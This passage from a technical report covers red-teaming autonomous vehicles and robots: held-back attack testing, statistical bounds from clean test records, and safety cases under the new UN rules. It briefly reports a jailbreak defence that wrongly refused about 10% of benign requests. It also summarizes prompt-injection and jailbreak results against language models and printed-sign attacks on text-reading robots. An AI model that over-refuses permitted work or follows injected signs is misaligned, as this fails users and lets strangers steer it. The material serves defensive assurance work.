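| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 | 70.8% |

Training against one attack helped the model resist the others up to a point, after which it kept improving against the known attack but got worse against the rest. A developer who tested only the known attack would have chosen the setting of 16 and thought it clearly better than 4. Training on a related attack that limits the total change to an image raised the average across the held-back attacks to 50.7, and training on both attacks together raised it only to 50.9.

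An average can also hide one attack that always works. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended models on 180 attacks (nine types at 20 strengths each). When the attacker could use whichever attack worked best, no model did better than random guessing. The images were tiny and came from a standard research dataset, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a car's cameras. But the review *Auto-ART* (April 2026) still ranks worst-case robustness to many types of attack as the field's most significant gap.

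Some newer defences do much better on unfamiliar attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence against jailbreaks of language models. After training only on plainly worded harmful requests, it rejected an average of 96.4% of attacks, almost the same as the 96.6% it achieved when also trained on two kinds of jailbreak. It also wrongly refused about 10% of the requests in a test for excessive caution. The jailbreaks all disguise a harmful request, so a defence can look for that request. Attacks on vehicles and robots that use tape on a lens, a striped fence or a crowd have much less in common.

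High detection rates need a similar check on false alarms, because a detector that flagged everything would catch every new attack. In *Jev-IDS* (2026), a study of detecting attacks on computer networks, one simple detector caught every attack of types missing from its labelled examples, but about four in ten of its alarms were false (a precision of 0.598).

An assessor can run the same kind of test on a vehicle. One team holds back several attacks while another builds the defences, without discussing those attacks with each other. Which attacks are held back matters more than how many. If the engineers have seen one sticker and the test uses another, a successful defence shows little about how the vehicle would handle tape or false laser returns. Holding back every attack on one channel, such as sound, makes the test harder and more informative. Once the engineers have seen the results and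 changed the design, the next test needs new attacks. Even these are new only to the defence, since the people running the test must already know them.

### What to record

A report that a team found three attacks is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort the team put into searching. At a minimum, the report should record the hours worked, the money spent, the number of attempts, the team's access and skills, and the version of the system under attack, along with any failures. Childs's contest reports, for example, list teams that ran out of time.

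Time to first success is a useful measure of how much work an attack takes, but only if it includes the time spent by testers who never succeeded. Suppose ten testers each spend up to 40 hours trying to make a delivery robot leave the pavement. Six succeed, after 5, 8, 12, 20, 25 and 38 hours, and four don't. The successful testers took 18 hours on average, but this ignores the 160 hours the others spent. All ten together spent 268 hours, or about 45 for each success. Two other useful measures are the time by which half of all the testers had succeeded, here 25 hours, and the time a beginner takes to repeat the attack from written notes.

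The number of attempts can change a success rate considerably. Before any adjustment, RedVLA's placements made OpenVLA behave unsafely in 38.7% of single trials. When each scene was tried five times, 49.0% of scenes produced unsafe behaviour at least once. That figure would have been 91% if every trial had the same, independent chance of causing it. Some scenes apparently cause the unsafe behaviour nearly every time and others almost never, so a tester gains more by changing the scene than by repeating it.

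The record must also show whether the attackers knew about the defence and had time to adapt to it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that tests with fixed attacks can overestimate security, because a real attacker who knows the defence will work around it. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 varied with the test. Wallace and colleagues report that the model resisted every human-written attack they replayed from an earlier contest, but when GPT-Red could develop new attacks in the same setting, just under 4% succeeded. On the strongest held-back attacks and scenarios, the model's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

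A failed attack is informative only if the attackers were competent. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends trying each attack on a similar model without the defence, and on one that the testers have deliberately broken. The same check works for hardware. If a team's laser equipment can't fool an unprotected lidar, its failure against a protected one shows nothing about the protection.

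### How exercises go wrong

The most common mistake is probably a narrow scope. A company may exclude public behaviour because the security department isn't responsible for it, or exclude suppliers because their contracts forbid testing. Each exclusion may be justified, but the report should list the excluded areas next to the findings so that readers don't assume the team examined them.

A red team may also share the designers' assumptions. Engineers who built a robotaxi may regard the fact that it stops for people as proof that it works. They are less likely than a protester or a bored teenager to see it as a way to control the car. Hiring an outside security firm solves only part of the problem if its staff think like the designers.

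Fixes often block only the attack that the red team demonstrated. If a printed sign misleads a drone, for example, a developer could add its exact wording to a filter, but different words might still succeed. The red team should therefore get the fix, an explanation of how it works and enough time to attack it again. Researchers also tend to test defences against old attacks. *The Last Line of Defense* (2025), a survey of defences against backdoors (hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model), found that the newest of the five most common test attacks dated from 2021.

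The last mistake is to treat an unsuccessful search as proof of safety. At Pwn2Own Automotive in 2024, Connor Ford couldn't get an attack on a Phoenix Contact charger to work in the time available. He broke into a different charger that same day, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. Two other teams then broke into the Phoenix Contact charger, each using a chain of flaws that included one already known. If only Ford had tested it, the contest would have recorded just a failed attempt, even though the charger was vulnerable.

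## What a clean test record can and cannot show

If a red team tries an attack many times and it never works, the team can calculate an upper limit on the attack's success rate. The same calculation applies to cars that have driven a long way without a fatal crash. The limit depends on assumptions about how the trials relate to each other and to real use, and attackers often make those assumptions false.

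### The rule of three

Suppose an attack has the same chance p of working in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

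p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a success | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The first row applies to most of the sticker attacks on production cars, each of which failed in all three of its runs. Three failures can't rule out an attack that works more than half the time. A long record is still useful after one successful attack. With one success in n trials, the bound is about 4.7 / n, or 1.6% for 300 trials.

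The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. Calculating that probability would also require an estimate, made before the test, of how likely different rates are.

The bound depends heavily on whether the trials are independent. Suppose a team runs 300 trials over ten afternoons, 30 on each, and the light on a given afternoon decides whether the attack can work at all. The team has in effect run ten trials, so the bound is 26% rather than 1%. The success rate may also differ between conditions. If only 30 of the 300 trials took place in rain, the bound for an attacker who waits for rain is 9.5%.

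The system also has to stay the same, because if engineers change the software after a failure, the earlier trials tested a different system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the potential harm from a bad fix has no upper limit. They think the only way to gain confidence in the fix is to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

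### How much testing very low rates demand

For driving, each mile can count as a trial. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* gives this as the distance autonomous vehicles would have to drive without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

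Aircraft software has stricter targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for a first failure to 114 years. These figures assume a constant failure rate, and a varying rate would require even more testing.

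Finding and fixing bugs as they appear doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a model to the error rates of six experimental programs as their bugs were removed one by one. For one program, they estimated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini describe the limit in another way. If an observer has no prior opinion about a system, and it has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

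t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A delivery robot that has worked for 1,000 hours without an incident therefore has a 50% chance of working another 1,000 hours without one. A company with 100 such robots, each working ten hours a day, would reach those additional 1,000 hours on the first day.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). By then, engineers could simulate very long tests with modest resources, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the simulator and the program that judges the results were trustworthy. They also rejected the common reading of their earlier work as setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect.

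Robotaxis have driven enough to provide a lot of evidence about ordinary crashes. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It estimates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. That works out to about three crashes instead of 58. With three events, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about 7.8 / n, or 0.029 per million miles, which is about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21. The independent IIHS study *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covered about 50 million miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile.

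This record does not contradict California's decision to ban the cars from its freeways, because Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways and the crash count does not include cars that enter a closed lane without hitting anything. In Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Bryan Reimer of MIT also cautions that the cars and software keep changing, so a car today may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles.

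The record is much less informative about attacks, because a mile tests a car against an attack only if someone attempts that attack during it. If nobody has ever aimed a laser at the fleet's lidar, the 271.3 million miles contain no trials of that attack, and the rule of three gives no bound on its success rate. An operator could still say that successful laser attacks have happened less than about once per 90 million miles, but this predicts the future only if attempts stay as rare.

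### What prior evidence buys

An operator usually knows something about a car before it goes on the road, for example that a simple backup system can stop it if the main software fails. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the driving record. The analyst starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as the miles accumulate.

Choosing the prior is difficult because, when failures are very rare, the data do little to correct it, and a convenient but unjustified choice can determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this problem. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the car meets its design goal". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim being assessed.

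Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to autonomous vehicles. Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the death rate per mile is no higher than the design goal ε, and let p be the less demanding rate that the assessor wants to claim. In the worst case, the car either only just meets its goal or is only just worse than the claim. After n miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is then at least

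θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives, very nearly,

n = ln[19 × (1 − θ) / θ] / (p − ε)

The researchers set p to the human death rate and ε to a hundredth of that rate. With a prior confidence of 90%, the car needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. With a prior confidence of 10%, it needs 476 million.

The 69 million miles raise the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 95%, so most of that confidence comes from the prior. An assessor who started at 95% would need no miles. The result therefore depends heavily on the evidence for θ, which is hard to get. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula by which someone with no initial opinion of a development method would need to see eight successes in eight attempts before expecting a 90% chance of success on the ninth. Zhao and colleagues also show that, with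 only this prior knowledge, no amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the design goal.

The method has been extended to software updates and new cities. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing to support the same claim. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the assessor's strong prior confidence applied only to the old version.

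Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows or blocks the driving software's next move. It can fail by blocking a safe move or by allowing a dangerous one. If the log records that the monitor failed but not how, even attempts to use the data conservatively can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. Salako and Muhammad add that the monitor's successive decisions may depend on each other, so treating them as independent is at best an approximation.

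Prior evidence can help with some attacks. A company that checks digital signatures on its software updates has good reason to expect a forged update to fail, because many other systems have used such signatures for years. For an attack nobody has thought of, the company has no comparable record and no sound way to choose θ.

### The chance that the next session finds a new type

The methods so far concern a single kind of event, such as a death or the success of a particular attack. A red team may also want to know how likely it is to find a type of attack it hasn't seen yet. Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch insects in a rainforest and want to know how many of the insects there belong to species they haven't caught.

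The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives a simple answer:

chance that the next trial shows a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of trials

Suppose a red team has held 200 sessions and recorded one result for each:

| Result | Sessions |
|---|---|
| No successful attack | 150 |
| Blocking the car | 25 |
| Stickers on signs | 12 |
| False lidar returns | 8 |
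| Five other types, once each | 5 |

Five types have appeared exactly once, so the chance of finding a new type in session 201 is about 5 / 200, or 2.5%. If the team runs 40 more sessions the same way, it should expect to find about one new type.

To see why this works, imagine shuffling the 200 sessions and asking whether the last one showed something new. It did only if no other session had the same result, which is true of five sessions out of 200. More formally, let pᵢ be the chance that a session produces type i. The expected number of types seen exactly once, divided by n, is

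Σ pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

This is also the chance that a session produces a type missing from the other n − 1. The formula can be used without knowing how many types exist or how common they are, but only if sessions are independent and each type's chance of appearing stays the same from one session to the next.

The estimate is rough when the counts are small. The team saw five types exactly once, but could easily have seen two or nine, which would give estimates of 1% or 4.5%. If the team had seen every type at least twice, the estimate would be zero, which 200 sessions are plainly too few to justify.

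The estimate also depends on what the team counts as a type. If the five single cases all involved touching the car, and the team grouped them as "tampering", it would have seen one type five times, and the estimate would be zero. If the 12 sticker attacks used different designs, and the team counted each as a type, it would have seen 17 types once each, and the estimate would be 8.5%. The team should therefore define the types before it looks at the results. The 2.5% could represent one undiscovered type or a thousand much rarer ones, and it doesn't measure how much harm they could do.

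### What software testers learned from ecology

Software testers can run far more trials than a red team can on a test track. In fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program and monitors it for crashes and other unexpected behaviour. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as a captured animal and each kind of behaviour, such as a path through the code, as a species.

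The Good–Turing estimate then measures what Böhme calls residual risk. If the fuzzer has found no vulnerability, any vulnerability it finds next will be a new species, so the chance that the next input exposes one is at most the chance that it shows any new species. Böhme's example is a client who wants this chance to be below one in 100 million. That is less safe than it sounds, because a fuzzer that tries 1,000 inputs a second would get through 100 million in about 28 hours.

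Many fuzzers break the assumption that the chances stay the same. When an input reaches a new part of the program, the fuzzer creates more inputs like it, so what it finds next depends on what it has already found. Böhme calls this adaptive bias. After the fuzzer reaches a new part, the chance of finding more new behaviour can rise suddenly, and an estimate based mostly on earlier inputs will then be too low.

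Böhme tested the estimates by running the popular fuzzer AFL on six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate even though AFL's search is adaptive, and the bias shrank as the number of inputs grew. The reliability of such methods is still an open question. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a way to check related estimates of how much of a program a fuzzer can ever reach.

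A human red team adapts even more than a fuzzer. When one member discovers that a robot obeys printed text, the others may spend the next month testing it with printed signs. The resulting bias has little time to shrink over 200 sessions, compared with a fuzzer's billions of inputs. The team could reduce it by reserving some sessions for people who haven't heard about the earlier results, and basing the estimate on those sessions alone.

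### Where an attacker breaks the reasoning

Every estimate so far concerns another trial drawn in the same way as the earlier ones. Attackers choose their methods differently. Let qᵢ be the chance that a real attacker uses type i, while pᵢ is still the chance that a test session produces it. Two different sums then run over the types the team has not seen:

chance that the next test session shows a new type = Σ pᵢ

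chance that the next real attack is of a new type = Σ qᵢ

The Good–Turing estimate applies to the first sum. The operator wants to know the second, which could be anything from 0 to 100%.

For example, suppose one undiscovered type of attack would turn up in only one test session in 1,000. The chance that 200 sessions all miss it is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%. This type adds only 0.1 percentage points to the first sum. But someone who has discovered it can use it every time, so the second sum is 100% for that person's next attack. The 2.5% estimate for session 201 could still be accurate.

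Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. An attacker who knows what triggers one of these faults could cause the error every day.

The estimate would still be useful if the two sets of chances were not too far apart. If attackers use each unseen type at most four times as often as testers find it, the second sum is at most four times the first, or 10%. An operator might be able to defend this assumption for teenagers who annoy robots on impulse, but it is much harder to defend for people who plan their attacks, because they have good reason to prefer the types that the testers missed.

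Running more sessions can't reveal techniques that can't occur in today's tests. Before robots used models that could read, even a million sessions would not have revealed the attack with printed signs. The attack would not have been among the types seen once either, so the estimate would not have accounted for it. More sessions make the estimate more precise only for the techniques available to the testers at the time.

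The rule of three has the same weakness. A clean record of 300 sticker trials gives an upper bound on the success rate of those stickers under those conditions, but the bound does not apply to a new sticker that an attacker designs.

### The claim that survives

According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), a security assessor can use the Good–Turing method to estimate the probability that an attacker finds a vulnerability the assessor missed, provided that the attacker has similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. The estimate does not cover attackers with greater resources or a more efficient fuzzer.

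A robot company can make such a claim by recruiting testers who resemble the attackers it worries about. Suppose it picks 60 adults at random from the public, gives each €200 and eight hours, and asks them to make a delivery robot leave the pavement. They work separately, and none succeeds. By the rule of three, the company can say at 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such people would succeed with that version of the robot, in that place, with that much money and time. This bound covers any method the testers could have thought of, rather than just one technique, so it includes methods missing from the company's threat model.

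The claim is still weaker than it sounds, because a city has many more than 60 people. If the true success rate is 1%, all 60 testers would fail 55% of the time, so a clean record would be unsurprising. But if 1,000 people like them tried in a year, at least one would almost certainly succeed and could then show everyone else how to do it. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of any success among 1,000 people is below 10%, the company would need more than 28,000 testers without a single success.

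To test for attacks on software, a company could have AI agents run thousands of searches. A clean record from these searches would support a claim only about attackers who use the same or weaker agents. When a better agent becomes available to attackers, the company has to repeat the searches with that agent.

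## Building a safety case that allows for unknown attacks

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A clean test record supports only a narrow claim by itself, so engineers combine it with other evidence, such as the design of the brakes, to help someone decide whether the system should operate. They can also allow for attacks that nobody has thought of if their argument doesn't depend on a list of attacks.

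### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car cannot drive faster than 20 km/h". The evidence might be a report of 500 test runs in which engineers commanded full speed and the car never passed 20 km/h. The argument is the reason those runs support the claim. For example, a separate circuit might cut the motor's power at 20 km/h, whatever the driving software commands.

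A claim such as "the car is acceptably safe" is too broad to test directly, so engineers split it into smaller claims until they have evidence for each one. They often draw the argument as a diagram of linked boxes, for example in Goal Structuring Notation. The diagram makes it easy to spot claims that lack evidence, but it can also make a weak argument look as tidy as a strong one.

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. The car might roll down a hill faster than 20 km/h with the motor off, which would make the claim false. The speed sensor in the tests might have read too low, which would make the evidence wrong. Or the evidence might be accurate but be about an older version of the circuit.

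An imaginary robotaxi carries up to four people around a town centre at no more than 20 km/h, with remote staff on call. Its safety case has to state which harms it covers. HORIBA MIRA (2023) lists harms that an automated vehicle can cause without hitting anything, including fire, injuries from hard braking or a moving door, and threats to a passenger's personal safety, such as an assault on board. The last of these is relevant to attacks because someone could block the car and then threaten the people inside.

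The safety case also has to cover more than the car. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) presents personal transport as a service that the vehicle is part of. For the robotaxi, that service would include the remote staff and the crews who collect stopped cars.

### Two ways to argue about attacks

One common strategy is to argue that every identified attack is mitigated. The top claim is that attacks pose an acceptable risk, and underneath it is one claim for each threat in the threat model, supported by tests of the relevant defence. Even if all these lower claims are true, they support the top claim only if there are no other serious attacks, since a single unlisted attack can make it false. Nobody can show that there are no others, so authors tend to leave this assumption unstated.

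The other strategy is to start from the harm and argue that it stays within a stated bound, whatever an attacker does from outside. For the imaginary robotaxi, the bound might have three parts: the car never hits anyone at more than 20 km/h, passengers can always get out within a minute, and a stopped car never blocks a road for more than 15 minutes. The argument rests on five premises about the car and the service.

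| Premise | Possible evidence | Defeater an attacker would look for |
|---|---|---|
| A separate circuit limits the speed to 20 km/h | Full-speed commands from the driving computer on a test track | A false speed reading, or a steep hill |
| A second set of sensors, with its own simple controller, brakes for anything close ahead | Tests with the main sensors switched off | One action that fools both sets |
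| The brakes and doors can't apply dangerous force | Measurements of force and deceleration | A person in a position that the measurements didn't cover |
| The driving software, remote staff and update server can't override these protections | Inspection of the wiring, and attempts to override them | A forgotten connection, such as a maintenance tool |
| The car stops safely if anything goes wrong | Tests with deliberate faults, and recovery drills | A way to stop the car in a bad place, or the whole fleet at once |

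The claim that the bound holds whatever an attacker does still needs a limit, because someone with a workshop and a few hours could remove the speed circuit. The safety case should therefore include the assumption that nobody has altered the protective parts, and a separate argument about security at the depot.

The second strategy is stronger against unknown attacks because its premises are about a few parts that engineers can inspect, rather than every attack that someone might think of. Engineers also don't have to explain how the driving software makes its decisions, because a speed circuit outside the software works the same way however the software reaches them. Some newer cars use a single AI model for the whole task from perception to decision. A Japanese paper on the UN rules, summarised by the vehicle regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, raises the concern that people have limited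 insight into how such models decide.

Low speed makes the other premises easier to satisfy. The distance a car needs to stop is

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the robotaxi needs 4.8 metres to stop from 20 km/h and 23.5 metres from 50 km/h. At 20 km/h, a simple short-range sensor is enough, and to cause a collision an attacker has to hide a person from it until the car is less than 5 metres away.

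The drawback is that the service is slow. A robotaxi on a freeway at 100 km/h has 25 times as much kinetic energy as it would at 20 km/h, and stopping in a freeway lane is itself dangerous. The robotaxi's operator can use parts of the argument, such as separate controls, but can't promise a bound this low.

### Testing each premise against an attacker

The speed premise is probably the strongest, because it doesn't depend on judging what is on the road. But if the circuit takes its speed reading from the same wheel sensor as the driving software, someone who falsifies that signal defeats both. A second reading, for instance from the motor, would remove this defeater. The premise also doesn't show that 20 km/h is harmless. A car moving at walking pace can kill a person lying under it, so the safety case must also include evidence about the injuries that remain possible.

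To challenge the second premise, an attacker would look for one action that fools both sets of sensors. The two sets may share a power supply or a mounting bracket, or both may be bad at detecting the same kind of object.

If the controller brakes only when it detects an obstacle, an attacker can keep it from braking by covering its sensors. A safer default is to let the car move only while the controller has positive evidence of a clear path. Covering the sensors then stops the car, and to cause a collision the attacker would have to forge a clear path for both sets of sensors at once. The attack that Khan and colleagues simulated, in which two sensors detect the same nonexistent object, would only make this robotaxi stop. The operator should worry more about an attack that hides a real person from both sets.

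Limits on force conflict with the need to stop quickly. Hard braking can throw an unbelted passenger forward, so the designers might halve the maximum deceleration to 2.5 metres per second squared. The stopping distance would then rise from 4.8 to 7.8 metres, and the short-range sensor would have to detect obstacles farther away. An attacker who knew the limit could step out 6 metres ahead, too close for the vehicle to stop in time. The safety case therefore has to state one deceleration and use it in both premises. Otherwise one engineer may assume gentle braking to show that passengers are safe, while another assumes hard braking to show that pedestrians are safe.

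Keeping the protections separate from everything else is harder in practice than on a drawing. If the update server can change the software in the speed circuit, someone who controls the server can remove the speed limit from every car. If it can't, the company has to visit each car to repair a flaw. Blocking remote changes seems better for a circuit simple enough to need few repairs. A connection that a supplier added for diagnosis could also bypass the separation, so an inspector has to check the finished car as well as its drawings.

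The hardest premise to defend is that the car can stop safely, because the other protections all rely on it and an attacker can trigger a stop on purpose. Where the car stops also matters. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her too. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres, according to a report Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Nobody attacked the car, but pulling over was meant to be the safe response, and the accident shows that a safe stop needs its own evidence about what is around and under the vehicle.

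A bound that holds for one car may also fail for a fleet. Suppose the company has 300 cars and 20 recovery drivers, and each driver takes 15 minutes to reach and move a car. If one car stops, the company keeps its promise to clear the road within 15 minutes. If all 300 stop, the drivers clear 20 cars every 15 minutes, and the last one blocks its road for 3 hours and 45 minutes. So the claim is false for any attack that stops more than 20 cars at once. The company could hire more drivers, let the police move the cars, or design the cars so that no single event can stop more than 20. It could also state a weaker bound so that the city knows what to expect.

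### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that the rules come in two parallel texts because countries belong to different agreements. UN Regulation 185 is for places where an authority approves a vehicle before sale, such as the European Union and Japan. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, which each decide whether to put it into national law.

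Regulation 185 can't take effect before the end of January 2027. Under a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would probably take effect in about a month, which was too early for this regulation. In the United States, the law firm Sidley expects that the government almost certainly won't copy the global text into its own regulations, though regulators may borrow from it. The road safety agency NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases.

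The rules contain few fixed tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the group that drafted them said they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case, and monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use. The safety management system is how the company organises itself to find and control risks, from development until after sale. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes the January draft, says this system must undergo periodic independent audits, both internal and external.

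In the safety case, the manufacturer must use claims, arguments and evidence to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk in the conditions it is designed for. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The system must also be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Sandhu and colleagues write that, after deployment, manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year.

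The rules treat deliberate attacks mainly as a cybersecurity problem. Manufacturers have to maintain cybersecurity controls throughout the vehicle's life, report cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications, and address foreseeable misuse. These duties are much better suited to a break-in at the update server than to an attack that uses a sign, a sticker or a crowd.

The draft official guidance listed a compromised safety-relevant control unit as an example of a reportable incident. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal would widen this to any identified cybersecurity threat to such a unit, including threats that have not yet succeeded. But tape on a lens doesn't compromise a control unit, so a manufacturer might report it only if it caused a collision or an emergency manoeuvre, and might then record the event as an ordinary accident.

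The comparison with a human driver covers some of the gap. A careful human would not drive at a pedestrian because a printed sign said to proceed, so a car that did would fall short of the standard in that situation. However, the draft guidance treats the standard as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. A manufacturer could reasonably compare average safety over millions of kilometres, where a rare attack would hardly affect the result.

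Several requirements are directly relevant to the premises of a bounding argument. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment under which the manufacturer describes how the vehicle responds to failures, including through fallback operation, redundancy and diverse systems. The manufacturer could use this description to argue that the backup brake still works when the main sensors fail. An assessor can also run confirmatory tests inside, at the edge of or outside the vehicle's intended conditions, and can choose them based on the manufacturer's claims. One useful test would be to switch off the main sensors and walk in front of the car.

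Other requirements create opportunities for attackers. Vehicles must support remote termination, which disables automated driving until someone with authority restores it. This is a sensible way to stop a dangerous fleet, but an attacker who gains control of the command can strand every vehicle in it. A safety case should therefore treat remote termination as a possible cause of harm as well as a protection, and show who can issue the command, how many vehicles it can disable at once, and how quickly the company can reverse it.

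Vehicles must also respond to "road safety agents" such as the police. Under the draft guidance, instructions may arrive through lights, sirens, audio messages or written signs, all of which are easier to imitate than a digital signature. Making the car obey more readily strengthens the claim that it cooperates with the police but weakens the claim that strangers can't control it. The safety case needs to present both claims together, with tests of both real and false instructions.

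The rules on stopping are still incomplete. A Canadian proposal would clarify that a vehicle's final position may be in a lane, on the shoulder or in a parking spot. In July 2026 the drafters put off deciding how to handle a stopping place that contributes to a collision before the vehicle has moved away. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, objected to a draft requirement that a vehicle remain stationary after a collision until a road safety agent directs it, noting that help may be slow to arrive. The requirement might also let an attacker hold a car in place by causing a minor bump, depending on what counts as a collision.

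Remote support is another gap. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* reports that Regulation 185 refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination. In October a British paper suggested that the next phase could include requirements for how a vehicle performs when expected remote support is unavailable. Until such requirements exist, a manufacturer whose cars depend on remote staff has to decide for itself how thoroughly to test the way they handle a cut connection or an overloaded control room.

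### Who checks the argument

The rules have few pass marks, so much depends on the people who review the safety case. Consumer Reports (2026) warned NHTSA that, without meaningful independent evaluation, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise". This is a particular concern in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Consumer Reports also wants companies to report miles driven along with crashes, because crash counts are hard to interpret without mileage. For attacks, the equivalent of mileage would be the number of attempts, which is much harder to collect.

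The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adoption of the global rules but argued that regulating a company's processes sets no minimum level of safety. In its view, outside review doesn't solve this, because the result still depends on the reviewers' judgement. It would prefer measurable performance requirements.

The alliance is right that two reviewers may disagree about the same case. But a fixed test can include only attacks known when it was written, and manufacturers can design to pass it. A measurable minimum is useful for known hazards, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of the car. For unknown attacks, a reviewer who finds a flaw in the argument is more useful than another passed test, but only if the reviewer can see the evidence. A British paper on approving driving systems separately from vehicles lists potential withholding of information among the problems. A supplier's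 secrecy could prevent anyone from checking the separation between controls.

### UL 4600 and the cybersecurity case

UL 4600 is a standard for the safety of autonomous products, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL. It sets out what a safety case must cover but not how the vehicle must perform. Much of it consists of prompts listing hazards, design faults and bad arguments that developers have to consider. It also calls for independent assessment and a security plan, but leaves most security methods to other standards.

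The prompts are a good way to keep authors from overlooking something that other people know. They can't include an attack that is new to everyone, but they can remind authors to question an assumption that the attack would exploit, such as the independence of two sensors.

Under UL 4600, developers should also monitor safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show a claim in the safety case is false. If the claim is that the car keeps a certain distance from other vehicles, the indicator might be how often it gets closer. The European Commission tested two possible indicators on recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and the time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

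These scores are encouraging about accidents, but an attack can corrupt the measurements behind them. If stripes make a stereo camera overestimate the distance to an obstacle, an indicator that uses the same camera will show a safe distance until the car hits the obstacle. An indicator meant to reveal attacks should therefore use data from a different sensor than the one it checks.

ISO/SAE 21434 requires a separate document, the cybersecurity case. In it, the manufacturer argues that the vehicle or component is adequately secure, citing earlier results such as the threat analysis and test reports. Because that earlier work begins with identified threats, the argument tends to be that the manufacturer has dealt with each of them. The manufacturer can also add a bounding argument, but the engineers who know about brakes and speed limits usually work on the safety case instead.

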